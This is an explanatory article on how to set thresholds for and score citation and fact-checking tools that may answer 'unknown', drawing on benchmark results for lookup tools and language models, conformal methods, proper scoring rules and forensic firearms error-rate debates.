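The casual reader has no "unknown" band. The band disappears when *u* is at least *ab*/(*a* + *b*), because one of the other answers is then always at least as good. That limit is 0.67 for the casual reader and 6.7 for the editor. Without the band, "exists" is the better answer whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*).

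Since only the ratios *u*/*a* and *u*/*b* matter, the editor just has to decide how many manual searches are worth doing to keep out one fabricated reference, and how many to avoid one false accusation. Calibration matters most near the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.90, because probabilities such as 0.93 and 0.99 lead to the same decision.

Near those thresholds, however, poor calibration can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier invented example, only 85% of the references that scored 0.95 were real. The editor would accept them all at an average cost of 1.5 each, when a search would have cost 1. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It instead chooses the two thresholds to satisfy two limits on how often the classifier abstains. This suits an editor who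 can't specify the costs but knows how many references the staff have time to check.

Developers also choose thresholds by maximising a score on labelled examples. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks up a citation, then has a language model compare it with the closest record and give a score from 0 to 10. The tool labels citations scoring below 1.25 as invented, those scoring 7.25 or above as correct, and the rest as real works with wrong details. The researchers tested pairs of cut-offs in steps of 0.25 on 190 citations and kept the pair with the best F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. The tool then chose the right label for 88.9% of 792 other citations.

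F1 doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, and about a third of the citations in that collection were invented. An editor who expects 2% to be invented would probably need a lower cut-off for "invented". The editor can change it by relabelling the saved scores, without new lookups. But the tool has no "unknown" label, so it labels a citation with no similar record as invented.

### Ten thousand references

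Suppose a conference receives 10,000 references, of which 2%, or 200, are fabricated. If bibtex-updater performed as it did on HALLMARK, with a detection rate of 0.820 and a false alarm rate of 0.051, it would flag 164 of the 200 fabricated references and about 500 of the 9,800 real ones. Only about a quarter of these 664 flags would be correct.

Kim and colleagues made the same calculation for language models that judge references from memory. The table converts their rates into numbers of references.

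| Checker | References flagged | Fabricated among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 664 | 164 | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 585 | 95 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,690 | 181 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,761 | 183 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,195 | 167 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5,395 | 172 | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6,285 | 179 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7,062 | 182 | 2.6% |

The last four models detect more fabrications than bibtex-updater, but fewer than 5% of their flags are correct. A flag from DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changes the 2% probability that a reference is fabricated.

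The ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate determines precision at any given base rate. Before the check, the odds that a reference is fabricated are 1 to 49. For bibtex-updater the ratio is about 16, so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25%. For GPT-5.1 the ratio is only about 2. A low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee high precision. Checking only DOIs wrongly flags 4.3% of real references, but it catches so few fabrications that its precision is 9.4%.

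Under the editor's thresholds, a reference that bibtex-updater flags should get the verdict "unknown", because it still has a 0.75 probability of being real. A reference that GPT-5.1 flags has a 0.96 probability of being real, so the editor should accept it despite the flag. A verdict of "does not exist" would require the probability that a flagged reference is real to be below 0.05. With a detection rate of 0.82, the false alarm rate would have to be below one in a thousand.

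The number of searches a user would do to avoid one missed fabrication also determines whether a higher detection rate is worth the extra work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 19 more fabrications than bibtex-updater but raises about 1,100 more flags, or 57 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile for the lawyer, who would do 200 searches to avoid one invented case, but not for the editor, who would do ten. DeepSeek-V3.2 raises about 350 extra flags for each extra catch, which is too many for either of them. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend a low false alarm rate when reviewers' time is scarce, and a high detection rate when a missed fabrication would do serious harm or when people will filter the flags later.

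Precision rises quickly as fabrication becomes more common. If 30% of references were fabricated, as might happen in a chatbot's reading list, 71.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be correct instead of 10.7%.

### Asking a model after a failed search

A model that is too unreliable to check every reference may still help with those that a lookup can't settle. In the earlier example of 10,000 references, an index returned nothing for 198 fabricated references and 490 real ones. Since 71% of these 688 are real, the editor should give them all the verdict "unknown".

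The model in the earlier example recognised 80% of real papers from before its training ended and 2% of fabricated ones. If all the papers here are that old, it recognises 392 real references and four fabricated ones among the 688. A recognised reference is real with probability 0.99, so its verdict becomes "exists". The model doesn't recognise the other 98 real references and 194 fabricated ones. An unrecognised reference is real with probability 0.34, so the editor's verdict is still "unknown". The model has reduced the number of manual searches from 688 to 292, but it hasn't justified any verdict of "does not exist".

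The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to recognise a paper that the index lacks as one that it contains. This is optimistic, because an obscure thesis may be missing from both the index and the model's memory if few people have written about it. More than 98 real works would then remain in the unfamiliar group, and the probability that an unfamiliar reference is fabricated would be lower than calculated.

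### Lookups first, then a model

Kim and colleagues tested a cascade, a checker that works in this order. First, bibtex-updater marks each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain ones go to a language model, which can run up to five more lookups for each.

The first stage settled 882 of the 1,119 references in HALLMARK's main test, marking 498 as real and 384 as fabricated. The other 237 went to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which classified 151 as fabricated and two as real, and left 84 unresolved. With those 84 counted as fabricated, the cascade had a detection rate of 0.990 and a false alarm rate of 0.037.

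The order of the stages strongly affects the false alarm rate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reference and could consult bibtex-updater at will, it had the same detection rate but wrongly flagged 43% of the real references. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate was 47.0% in that arrangement and 3.9% in the cascade. In the cascade, the model receives only references that the first stage hasn't verified, so it can't overrule a good record.

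The model contributed almost nothing to this result. With the 84 unresolved references counted as fabricated, the cascade flagged 235 of the 237 that reached the second stage. Flagging all 237 without a model would have changed only two answers, giving a detection rate of at least 0.990 and a false alarm rate of at most 0.041. This works here because at least 216 of the 237 were fabricated. In an ordinary reference list, real works missing from the indexes would make up far more of the uncertain group, and flagging them all would be a serious mistake. A model might be more useful there, but this test provides little evidence either way.

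Another of their tests provides better evidence that a model can help. It used 341 citations to journal articles that ChatGPT had produced on 42 topics, and 172 of the citations were real and correctly described. Alone, bibtex-updater detected 92.9% of the faulty citations and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the correct ones. GPT-5.1 with access to the tool detected 97.5% and wrongly flagged 4.5%, though it left 22 citations undecided. Some of the improvement came from 12 citations that listed the wrong authors for real articles. The tool alone caught three of them, while GPT-5.1 ruled on seven and caught four. GPT-5.1 saw every citation, so this wasn't a cascade. The same arrangement had produced many false alarms on the main benchmark but didn't here, probably because these articles were well indexed and the tool seldom returned an ambiguous record.

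Kim and colleagues designed bibtex-updater together with the benchmark, so the cascade's results are also an upper bound. They haven't yet tried another tool in the first stage. On a second set of references, the false alarm rate was 0.058. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 35% of the cascade's flags would be correct at the first set's false alarm rate and 26% at the second's. If a real work with wrong details doesn't count as a fabrication, bibtex-updater alone does better than the cascade.

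The cost rule suggests that the first stage of a cascade should answer "unknown" more readily than the last. An "unknown" from the last stage takes a person's time, but one from the first may take only a model query. If a query cost the editor 0.05 and always settled the item correctly, the first stage's thresholds would be 0.995 and 0.0025 instead of 0.90 and 0.05. Real models make mistakes and leave some items for people, so an "unknown" costs more than the query alone, and the best thresholds lie between these two pairs.

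### Rules that withdraw a verdict

A checker can also reach "unknown" by fixed rules that withdraw a verdict when something is wrong with its justification. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured what such rules do to correct and incorrect verdicts. Their system finds passages about a claim and gives up to eight of them to a language model, which acts as the judge. The judge returns a verdict, an assessment of each passage and a written explanation. A program then replaces the verdict with "not enough information" if it breaks any of four rules:

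- **Matching passage:** "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge assessed the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** passages on opposite sides require the verdict "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- **Attribution:** if the claim reports what somebody said, a second model call must confirm that the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

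The researchers used 293 claims from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. In the main test, the system searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence, to limit errors from poor searches. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. The system withdrew 24 verdicts under the rules.

| Rule | Verdicts withdrawn | Had been correct | Became correct | Wrong before and after |
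|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Overall, the number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. The loss was in AVeriTeC, whose claims come from real public debate. Correct verdicts there fell from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than a program would get by always answering "refuted".

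The attribution rule caused most of the errors, partly because it looked for words such as "said" and "declared". It sent the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" for review because the program treated "states" as a verb. It also reviewed a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and withdrew a correct refutation of it.

The rule about matching passages caught a different problem. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly explained that the evidence refuted the claim, but gave the verdict "supported". The rule detected the contradiction but could only return "not enough information". This happened with five claims, and a program that took the verdict from the judge's assessments of the passages would have been right about all five.

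Accuracy understates the value of these rules because it treats answering "not enough information" about a false claim as being as bad as answering "supported". The matching and attribution rules together withdrew ten correct verdicts and nine wrong ones. By the cost rule, they are worth having if a wrong verdict is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary "not enough information", a condition the editor's costs easily meet. A better attribution rule would give the same protection and withdraw fewer correct verdicts.

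The effect also depends on the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence, without the attribution rule. The other three rules withdrew 57 correct verdicts, turned 22 wrong ones into correct ones and replaced 35 wrong ones with other wrong answers. The net change ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for one judge to a loss of 15 for another. The judge that lost 15 often reported low coverage even when its verdict was right. The researchers had used the main test's claims while developing the system, so the figures may differ on new claims.

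An existence checker could apply the same idea by withdrawing a "does not exist" verdict whenever a lookup has failed. Its developers should then count both the correct verdicts this rule withdraws and the false accusations it prevents.

### A threshold on calibrated confidence

The fact-checker in *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) retrieves passages from Wikipedia, generates 16 possible verdicts with explanations, and uses a second model to test how well the passages support each one. A calibrator, fitted on 10,000 labelled examples, then estimates the probability that the chosen verdict is right. The system answers "uncertain" if this probability is below 0.60 or if the second model's score is below 0.55.

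By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.60 suits someone who considers a wrong verdict 2.5 times as bad as an "uncertain" one. The editor, who considers printing a fabricated reference ten times as bad as having to do a search, would need a probability of at least 0.90 before accepting a reference. If the probabilities are calibrated, the editor could raise the threshold to 0.90 without retraining anything.

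The system's calibration error on FEVER was 0.0125, and 84.7% of its verdicts were correct. Without the calibrator, the error rose to 0.0312 and accuracy fell to 77.5%. But Dixit and Pandey examined 250 wrong answers and found that the system was most overconfident when it had retrieved the wrong evidence, often a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The passages then seemed to settle the claim, so the confidence stayed high and the threshold didn't help. A citation checker that retrieves the wrong paper for a chimeric reference could fail the same way.

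Other systems let the model decide when to abstain. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested one such system on 95 claims. GPT-5.4 searched for evidence and could answer "uncertain" if it found the evidence too weak. It abstained on six claims and judged 97.8% of the rest correctly. The same model with an ordinary web search answered all 95 and judged 97.9% correctly. Each version made two mistakes, so abstaining had no visible benefit. The test set is too small and too easy to show that this kind of abstention never helps. However, when the model decides whether to abstain, the user has no threshold to adjust.

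### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that worked on past references may fail on new ones. Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples in a way that limits how often this happens. They work with any score, calibrated or not, though a poor score leads to a less useful threshold.

Suppose an editor wants to flag no more than 5% of real references. They score 199 references that are certainly real and set the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score. A new real reference from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the cut-off is at most 10 in 200, or 5%. In general, for *n* examples and a permitted error rate *α*, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting down from the highest. In this example that is position 190, the tenth-lowest score. *Though Language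 Models Err While They Strive* (2026) uses the same formula.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the examples and the new item were equally likely to arrive in any order. A random sample of a journal's recent references may meet this assumption. The assumption fails if the new references are more recent than the model's training data, or come from another field or a different language model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes a threshold on held-out questions, but claims no conformal guarantee for it, including when the mix of questions changes.

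Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all items, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calls "marginal". If a tenth of the real references are theses, a checker could wrongly flag 41% of the theses and 1% of everything else and still meet the 5% limit. Limiting false alarms also doesn't ensure that most flags are correct. Among 10,000 references with 200 fabrications, a 5% limit allows 490 false alarms, so even a checker that caught every fabrication could have a precision of only 29%.

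Guarantees also differ in which error rate they cover. Some methods limit the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly. A system that answered 20% of questions could meet a 5% limit even if a quarter of its answers were wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among the answers is more useful, since people can see whether a system has answered.

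A strict limit on the error rate among answered items forces a weak system to abstain often. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a proof that a system whose error rate *μ* exceeds the permitted rate *α* must abstain on at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of the items. For example, a system that is wrong 25% of the time must abstain on at least 21% of items to bring its error rate down to 5%. This minimum assumes that it abstains only on items it would have got wrong.

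The same paper, which studies programs that turn questions into database queries, found that the reported risk depends on how answers are labelled as correct. If a faulty lookup labelled references as "real" or "fabricated", the guarantee would apply to agreement with that lookup, not to whether the papers exist. İlter's first audit would have supplied hundreds of real papers labelled as fabricated.

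*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, compares conformal methods with formal verification, which proves that a program meets an exact specification. A proof covers every case within the specification, while a conformal guarantee limits the error rate under an assumption about the data, so neither is simply stronger. The survey recommends using proofs where someone can write a specification, using conformal methods elsewhere, and stating clearly what each one covers. In a cascade, one could prove that a failed lookup never leads to a "does not exist" verdict, and use a conformal threshold for the model's scores.

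Conformal methods can also give a guarantee for a whole reference list, without assuming that fabrications are independent. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the procedure for the claims in a chatbot's answer. To apply it to references, an editor takes a set of labelled lists and records the highest score of any fabricated reference in each. With 99 lists and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest of these scores. If the editor keeps only the references that score above it, at least 90% of new lists will contain no fabrication. But if fewer than one list in ten contains a fabrication before filtering, that guarantee would hold without removing anything, so the editor would need a stricter one. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 labelled lists. With 99, the cut-off is the highest score of any fabricated reference in them.

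## Scoring a checker that may answer "unknown"

A checker that can abstain has no single error rate, because the rate depends on how one counts the "unknown" answers. Kim and colleagues scored bibtex-updater, the lookup tool they built alongside HALLMARK, in three ways. The rates they published imply these counts for the main test:

| | "Does not exist" | "Unknown" | "Exists" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
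| Fabricated | 497 | 105 | 4 | 606 |
| Real | 26 | 49 | 438 | 513 |

The tool gave a verdict on 965 of the 1,119 references, so its coverage was 86%. Only four of its 442 "exists" verdicts were wrong. Its overall score depends on how we count the 154 "unknown" answers in the middle column.

### Three ways to count "unknown"

One can leave these references out, count them as "exists", or count them as "does not exist".

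| Treatment of "unknown" | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.992 | 0.056 | 25% |
| Count as "exists" | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% |
| Count as "does not exist" | 0.987 | 0.140 | 13% |

If one leaves them out, the tool caught 497 of 501 fabrications. If one counts them as "exists", the other 105 fabrications become misses. Counting them as "does not exist" recovers nearly all of those 105 but turns most of the 49 real references into false alarms. (Flagging all 154 would give 0.993 and 0.146, so the scoring program probably left a few unflagged.)

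Precision is the same in the first two rows because the tool raised the same 523 flags in both. Combining the rates in the first row with a 2% base rate would give a precision of 27%, which is slightly too high. The tool abstains more often on fabricated references than on real ones, so fewer than 2% of the references it rules on are fabricated.

How to score "unknown" depends on what happens to the reference next. If an editor prints everything that the checker doesn't flag, "unknown" has the same effect as "exists". If software blocks every reference that the checker can't confirm, "unknown" has the same effect as "does not exist". If a person looks up each unknown reference, "unknown" shouldn't be scored as either verdict, and the number of searches should be counted separately. A score that leaves out the unknowns measures only how reliable the checker is when it gives a verdict.

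Published comparisons can treat "unknown" answers differently for different checkers. In their main results, Kim and colleagues leave out the "uncertain" answers of language models but count those of bibtex-updater as "exists". This makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear to detect more fabrications (0.916) than bibtex-updater (0.820). When "uncertain" answers are left out for both, bibtex-updater detects more (0.992) and raises far fewer false alarms.

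### Why coverage belongs beside accuracy

If unknowns are left out of the scoring, a useless checker can get perfect results. Suppose a checker flags one reference dated 2031, accepts one famous paper and answers "unknown" to the other 1,117. Its detection rate is 100% and its false alarm rate is zero. The problem is visible only in its coverage, which is 0.2%.

Less extreme cases happen by accident. On HALLMARK's second set of 831 references, 180 of DeepSeek-R1's answers were "uncertain" only because calls to the model had failed. The model's detection rate was 0.809 when those answers were left out and 0.644 when they were counted as "exists". The results file for that run still recorded complete coverage, as did 13 of the 41 other files for runs with abstentions. Kim and colleagues therefore took the coverage figures in their main results from a separate file.

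Coverage also depends on the prompt. When Kim and colleagues encouraged GPT-5.1 to abstain, it abstained on 29 of 150 references instead of none. Its false alarm rate fell from 0.580 to 0.250, and its detection rate fell from 0.914 to 0.800. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on only six more references, yet its false alarm rate fell from 0.121 to 0.015 and its detection rate from 0.909 to 0.667. Six abstentions can't explain changes that large, so the new wording must also have made the model more likely to answer "exists".

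A change in subject area can have a larger effect. On 152 real biomedical papers, bibtex-updater had a false alarm rate of 0.112 with unknowns counted as "exists". Kim and colleagues conclude that outside machine learning the tool loses coverage, not precision. But it gave a verdict on only 29% of the biomedical papers, or about 44. If all 17 false alarms were among those, as this way of counting implies, it wrongly flagged about 39% of the real papers it ruled on. That figure is rough because the published counts for this collection are slightly inconsistent, but it is far above the 5.6% in the main test.

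### Dropping the least certain answers

If a checker gives confidence scores, its users can choose the coverage. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as they lower it. The least confident answers are removed first, and the curve plots the error rate of the remaining answers against the share that remains. As coverage falls, the error rate also falls if errors are concentrated among the less confident answers, but stays the same if errors are equally common at every level of confidence.

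*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports such a curve for Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities and writes no text. For each of 495 claims, human annotators had judged whether a paired document supported it. Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims. This rate was 18.7% among the most confident 83% of its answers, 10.7% among the most confident 56%, and 2.1% among the most confident 35%.

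The shape of the curve depends on how well the scores separate a checker's right answers from its wrong ones, which is different from how well they separate true claims from false ones. Jev's AUC was 0.868 for separating supported from unsupported claims, but only 0.722 for separating its own right answers from its mistakes. Overall accuracy was no better when Do Rosario and Atef sent Jev's least confident answers to GPT-6 Astra than when they sent the same share at random. GPT-6 Astra was about as accurate as Jev and approved only 14.1% of the unsupported claims, but its provider doesn't release token probabilities, so they couldn't draw a curve for it.

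Kim and colleagues measured how the false alarm rate changes when models abstain on the least certain tenth of their answers.

| Model | False alarm rate, all answers | Most certain 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.154 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.161 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.623 | 0.581 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.702 | 0.699 |

The two Claude models often had low confidence when they wrongly flagged a real paper, so letting them answer "unknown" removes many of those errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as confident when it wrongly flagged a real paper as in its other answers, so allowing "unknown" hardly helps.

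Compared with accepting every reference it can't settle, abstaining doesn't lower bibtex-updater's false alarm rate either, but for a different reason. The tool mostly abstains when it finds no record to compare with the reference, whereas most of its flags come from records that contradict the reference. Leaving out the abstentions therefore removes none of its 26 false alarms and only reduces the number of real references from 513 to 464, which raises the rate from 0.051 to 0.056. Compared with flagging the references it can't settle, abstaining lowers the rate from 0.140 to 0.056.

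### Scoring the probabilities themselves

A risk-coverage curve uses only the order of the scores. To judge them as probabilities, one needs a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the checker reports the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the item is real and 0 if it is not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is:

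*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln *p* for a real item and −ln(1 − *p*) for a fabricated one, and its expected value is also smallest at *p* = *q*. The plain difference between probability and outcome is not a proper rule because it rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but reporting 1 lowers it to 0.30.

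In the invented example of one hundred references, the second checker's penalties are:

| Score | Real | Fabricated | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 4 | 8 | 3.16 | 9.27 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1 | 1.75 | 4.85 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 1 | 0.99 | 5.41 |
| Average per reference | | | 0.059 | 0.195 |

A checker that reported 0.90 for every reference would have no calibration error, since 90 of the 100 are real. But its average penalties would be higher, at 0.090 and 0.325. Proper scoring rules therefore reward a checker for distinguishing real references from fabricated ones as well as for being calibrated.

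The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the second checker had reported 1.00 instead of 0.99 for the last group, its Brier score would still be 0.059, but its logarithmic score would be infinite, because the checker would have assigned zero probability of fabrication to a fabricated reference.

The first checker's verdicts need numerical values before either rule can score them. Treating "exists" as 1 and "does not exist" as 0 seems natural, but "unknown" has no obvious value. If it is 0.5, the first checker's Brier score is 0.0675, which is worse than the second checker's 0.0590. If it is 0.9, the share of real references in the list, the first checker's score is 0.0587, which is slightly better than the second's. The first checker's logarithmic score is infinite in both cases because five of its definite verdicts are wrong, so the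 logarithmic rule also needs values less extreme than 1 and 0 for "exists" and "does not exist".

Assigning a penalty to each outcome is another way to put a value on "unknown". The editor described earlier set the penalty at 1 for a manual search, 10 for printing a fabrication and 20 for falsely accusing an author. The first checker accepts one fabrication, rejects four real references and leaves seven unknown, for a total penalty of 10 + 80 + 7 = 97. Looking up all 100 references by hand would give a total of 100. If the editor looked up the 12 flagged references instead of rejecting them, the total would fall to 10 + 12 + 7 = 29.

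### Ten certain mistakes

Jev's results show how much the logarithmic score can depend on a few answers. Its Brier score of 0.153 was better than the 0.250 for always answering 0.5, but its logarithmic score of 1.133 was much worse than the corresponding 0.693. Ten wrong answers that Jev gave as certain account for 62% of the logarithmic score but only about 13% of the Brier score.

Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, so a reported zero could be any value below 0.005. Do Rosario and Atef replaced zero with a tiny constant to avoid infinite penalties, and they recalculated the score with several other constants.

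| Value used for a reported zero | Jev's logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| 0.000000000000001 | 1.133 |
| 0.000001 | 0.715 |
| 0.001 | 0.575 |
| 0.005 | 0.544 |

Jev therefore looks worse than a constant 0.5 in the first two rows and better in the last two, even though its predictions are the same throughout. The last value is the most defensible because the reported zeros don't make any finer distinction. A published logarithmic score means little unless the researchers also state how they treated zeros.

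The ten errors are still a weakness. Jev reported a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 112 claims, so about 9% of its certain answers were wrong. If its rounded probabilities were accurate, we would expect fewer than one error among the 112.

### When the definition picks the winner

All these scores also depend on agreement about which references are fabricated. Four of HALLMARK's 14 types of fabrication involve works that exist: a real paper with the wrong venue, a preprint presented as a published paper, a list of authors shortened without saying so, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These types make up 139 of the 519 faulty references in the second set.

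Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers on that set twice, once without these references and once counting any flag on them as a false accusation. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth and is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for guessing.

| Checker | Counted as fabricated | Left out | Counted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
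| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater alone | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

The cascade leads under the first two definitions and bibtex-updater under the third. The cascade flags 99% of the real but badly described works and bibtex-updater flags 60%, so the cascade's score falls more when those flags count as errors. Leaving these works out changed the rank of 12 of the 20 checkers, and counting them as real changed the rank of 16.

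Conferences differ on what counts as a hallucinated reference. ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and they exclude wrong venues and a few missing authors. ICLR's account of its 2026 reviews groups nonexistent works with references whose details are badly wrong. ACL lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them.

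A high score on these four types may not reflect much checking. A simple program that used only surface features, such as which fields were present and their lengths, caught 39% of these faulty references and wrongly flagged about 10% of the real ones. This worked partly because the researchers made most of the faulty references by altering real entries, which left traces.

The definition also affects how to treat "unknown". In the main test, bibtex-updater flagged only 45% of the wrong venues and 22% of the shortened author lists. Many of the rest were abstentions, which the scoring counted as misses. An editor who wants to catch only works that don't exist wouldn't consider them misses.

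### Inconclusive bullets

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score abstentions. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. American judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit such evidence.

In the largest study, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, collected 8,640 comparisons from 173 examiners. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications and 961 correct eliminations, and gave 1,861 inconclusive answers. The published counts give three very different error rates for items from different guns:

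| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Include, but not as an error | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Count as an error | 66% | 51% |

Monson and colleagues reported the rates in the second row. Prosecutors relied on such low rates in *Abruquah v. State*, a murder case. According to the Maryland court's opinion, the defence expert David Faigman put the overall error rate at 53% for bullets and 44% for cartridge cases, and compared this to "flipping a coin". The published counts support those figures only if unsuitable and unclassified comparisons count as errors along with inconclusive answers. Counting only inconclusive answers as errors gives 52% and 43%. The comparison with a coin is also misleading, because a coin would produce false identifications about half the time.

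Faigman also argued that examiners in a study may choose "inconclusive" more often because they know it won't count against them. Checkers can likewise answer "unknown" more often when that answer isn't penalized. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, object that examiners chose which comparisons to judge and did well on those. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that the "inconclusive" option gives each examiner two thresholds, and the examiner abstains on everything between them. An examiner can therefore lower their error rate by moving the thresholds apart, without any improvement in skill.

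The choice matters less when inconclusive answers are rarer. Handwriting examiners wrongly concluded that one person had written both samples in 114 pairs that came from different people. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to the published error rate of 3.1%, because leaving out inconclusive answers raises it to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor successes and had also reported the 3.6% rate.

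Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, reject the search for one correct error rate. They argue that an inconclusive answer makes no claim about the source, so it is neither right nor wrong, and that researchers should publish the full table of all three answers for matching and nonmatching pairs. In one of their examples, two methods have identical error rates, but the first gives inconclusive answers for 10% of matching pairs and 40% of nonmatching ones, and the second does the reverse. An inconclusive answer therefore suggests different sources under the first method and the same source under the second.

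This happens with real examiners. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,811 comparisons by 228 examiners. The examiners correctly eliminated 99.1% of pairs from different guns when inconclusive answers are left out, but only 63.5% when they are included. They answered "inconclusive" on 35.9% of pairs from different guns and 6.5% of pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6. The factor was 3.2 for one model of pistol and 55.8 for another.

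An "unknown" from bibtex-updater also changes the probability that a reference is fabricated. In HALLMARK's main test, the tool answered "unknown" for 17% of fabricated references and 10% of real ones, so that answer multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 1.8. If 2% of references are fabricated, one marked "unknown" has a 3.6% chance of being fabricated. In the biomedical collection, the tool answered "unknown" for about 27% of fabricated references but 71% of real ones. There, the answer lowers the chance of fabrication from 2% to about 0.8%, so an editor would be wrong to treat it as a warning.

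## Measuring how often a model or a literature fabricates

People also use checkers to estimate how common fabrication is in a model's output or in a literature. Small errors matter more here than when an editor judges a single reference. A checker that wrongly flags one real paper in twenty will do so thousands of times in a large collection, and these false alarms can outnumber the fabrications.

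### From verdicts to a range

Suppose a checker examines 1,000 references and answers "exists" for 930, "does not exist" for 10 and "unknown" for 60. If all its definite verdicts are right, between 10 and 70 of the references are fabricated, or 1% to 7%. The range is as wide as the share of unknowns, so checking more references of the same kind won't narrow it.

Looking up some of the unknowns by hand narrows the range. If an editor picks 20 of the 60 at random and finds two fabrications, the best guess is six among the 60. Adding the 10 already known gives 16 in total, or 1.6%. With so small a sample, the true total could still be anywhere from about 12 to 27, but that range is much narrower than 10 to 70.

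A common shortcut is to leave out the unknowns and report 10 in 940, or 1.1%. This assumes that fabrication is as common among the unknowns as among the other references. Among the references bibtex-updater marked unknown, fabrication was more common than among the rest in the machine learning collection and less common in the biomedical one, so the shortcut can underestimate or overestimate the rate.

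The range also depends on the accuracy of the definite verdicts. In the hypothetical example of one hundred references, one of the 81 "exists" verdicts was wrong. At that rate, the 930 references marked "exists" here would include about 11 missed fabrications, more than the checker found.

### Adding up probabilities

Suppose a second checker gives each of 1,000 references a calibrated probability of 0.97 of being real. Each reference has a 0.03 chance of being fabricated, so the expected number of fabrications is 30. But an editor who converts the scores to verdicts before counting, accepting every reference above 0.90, will count zero fabrications.

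The expected number of fabrications is 30 whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the true number will usually lie between 19 and 41. It could be far from 30 in either direction if the fabrications come in clusters because a few authors pasted in whole lists from a chatbot.

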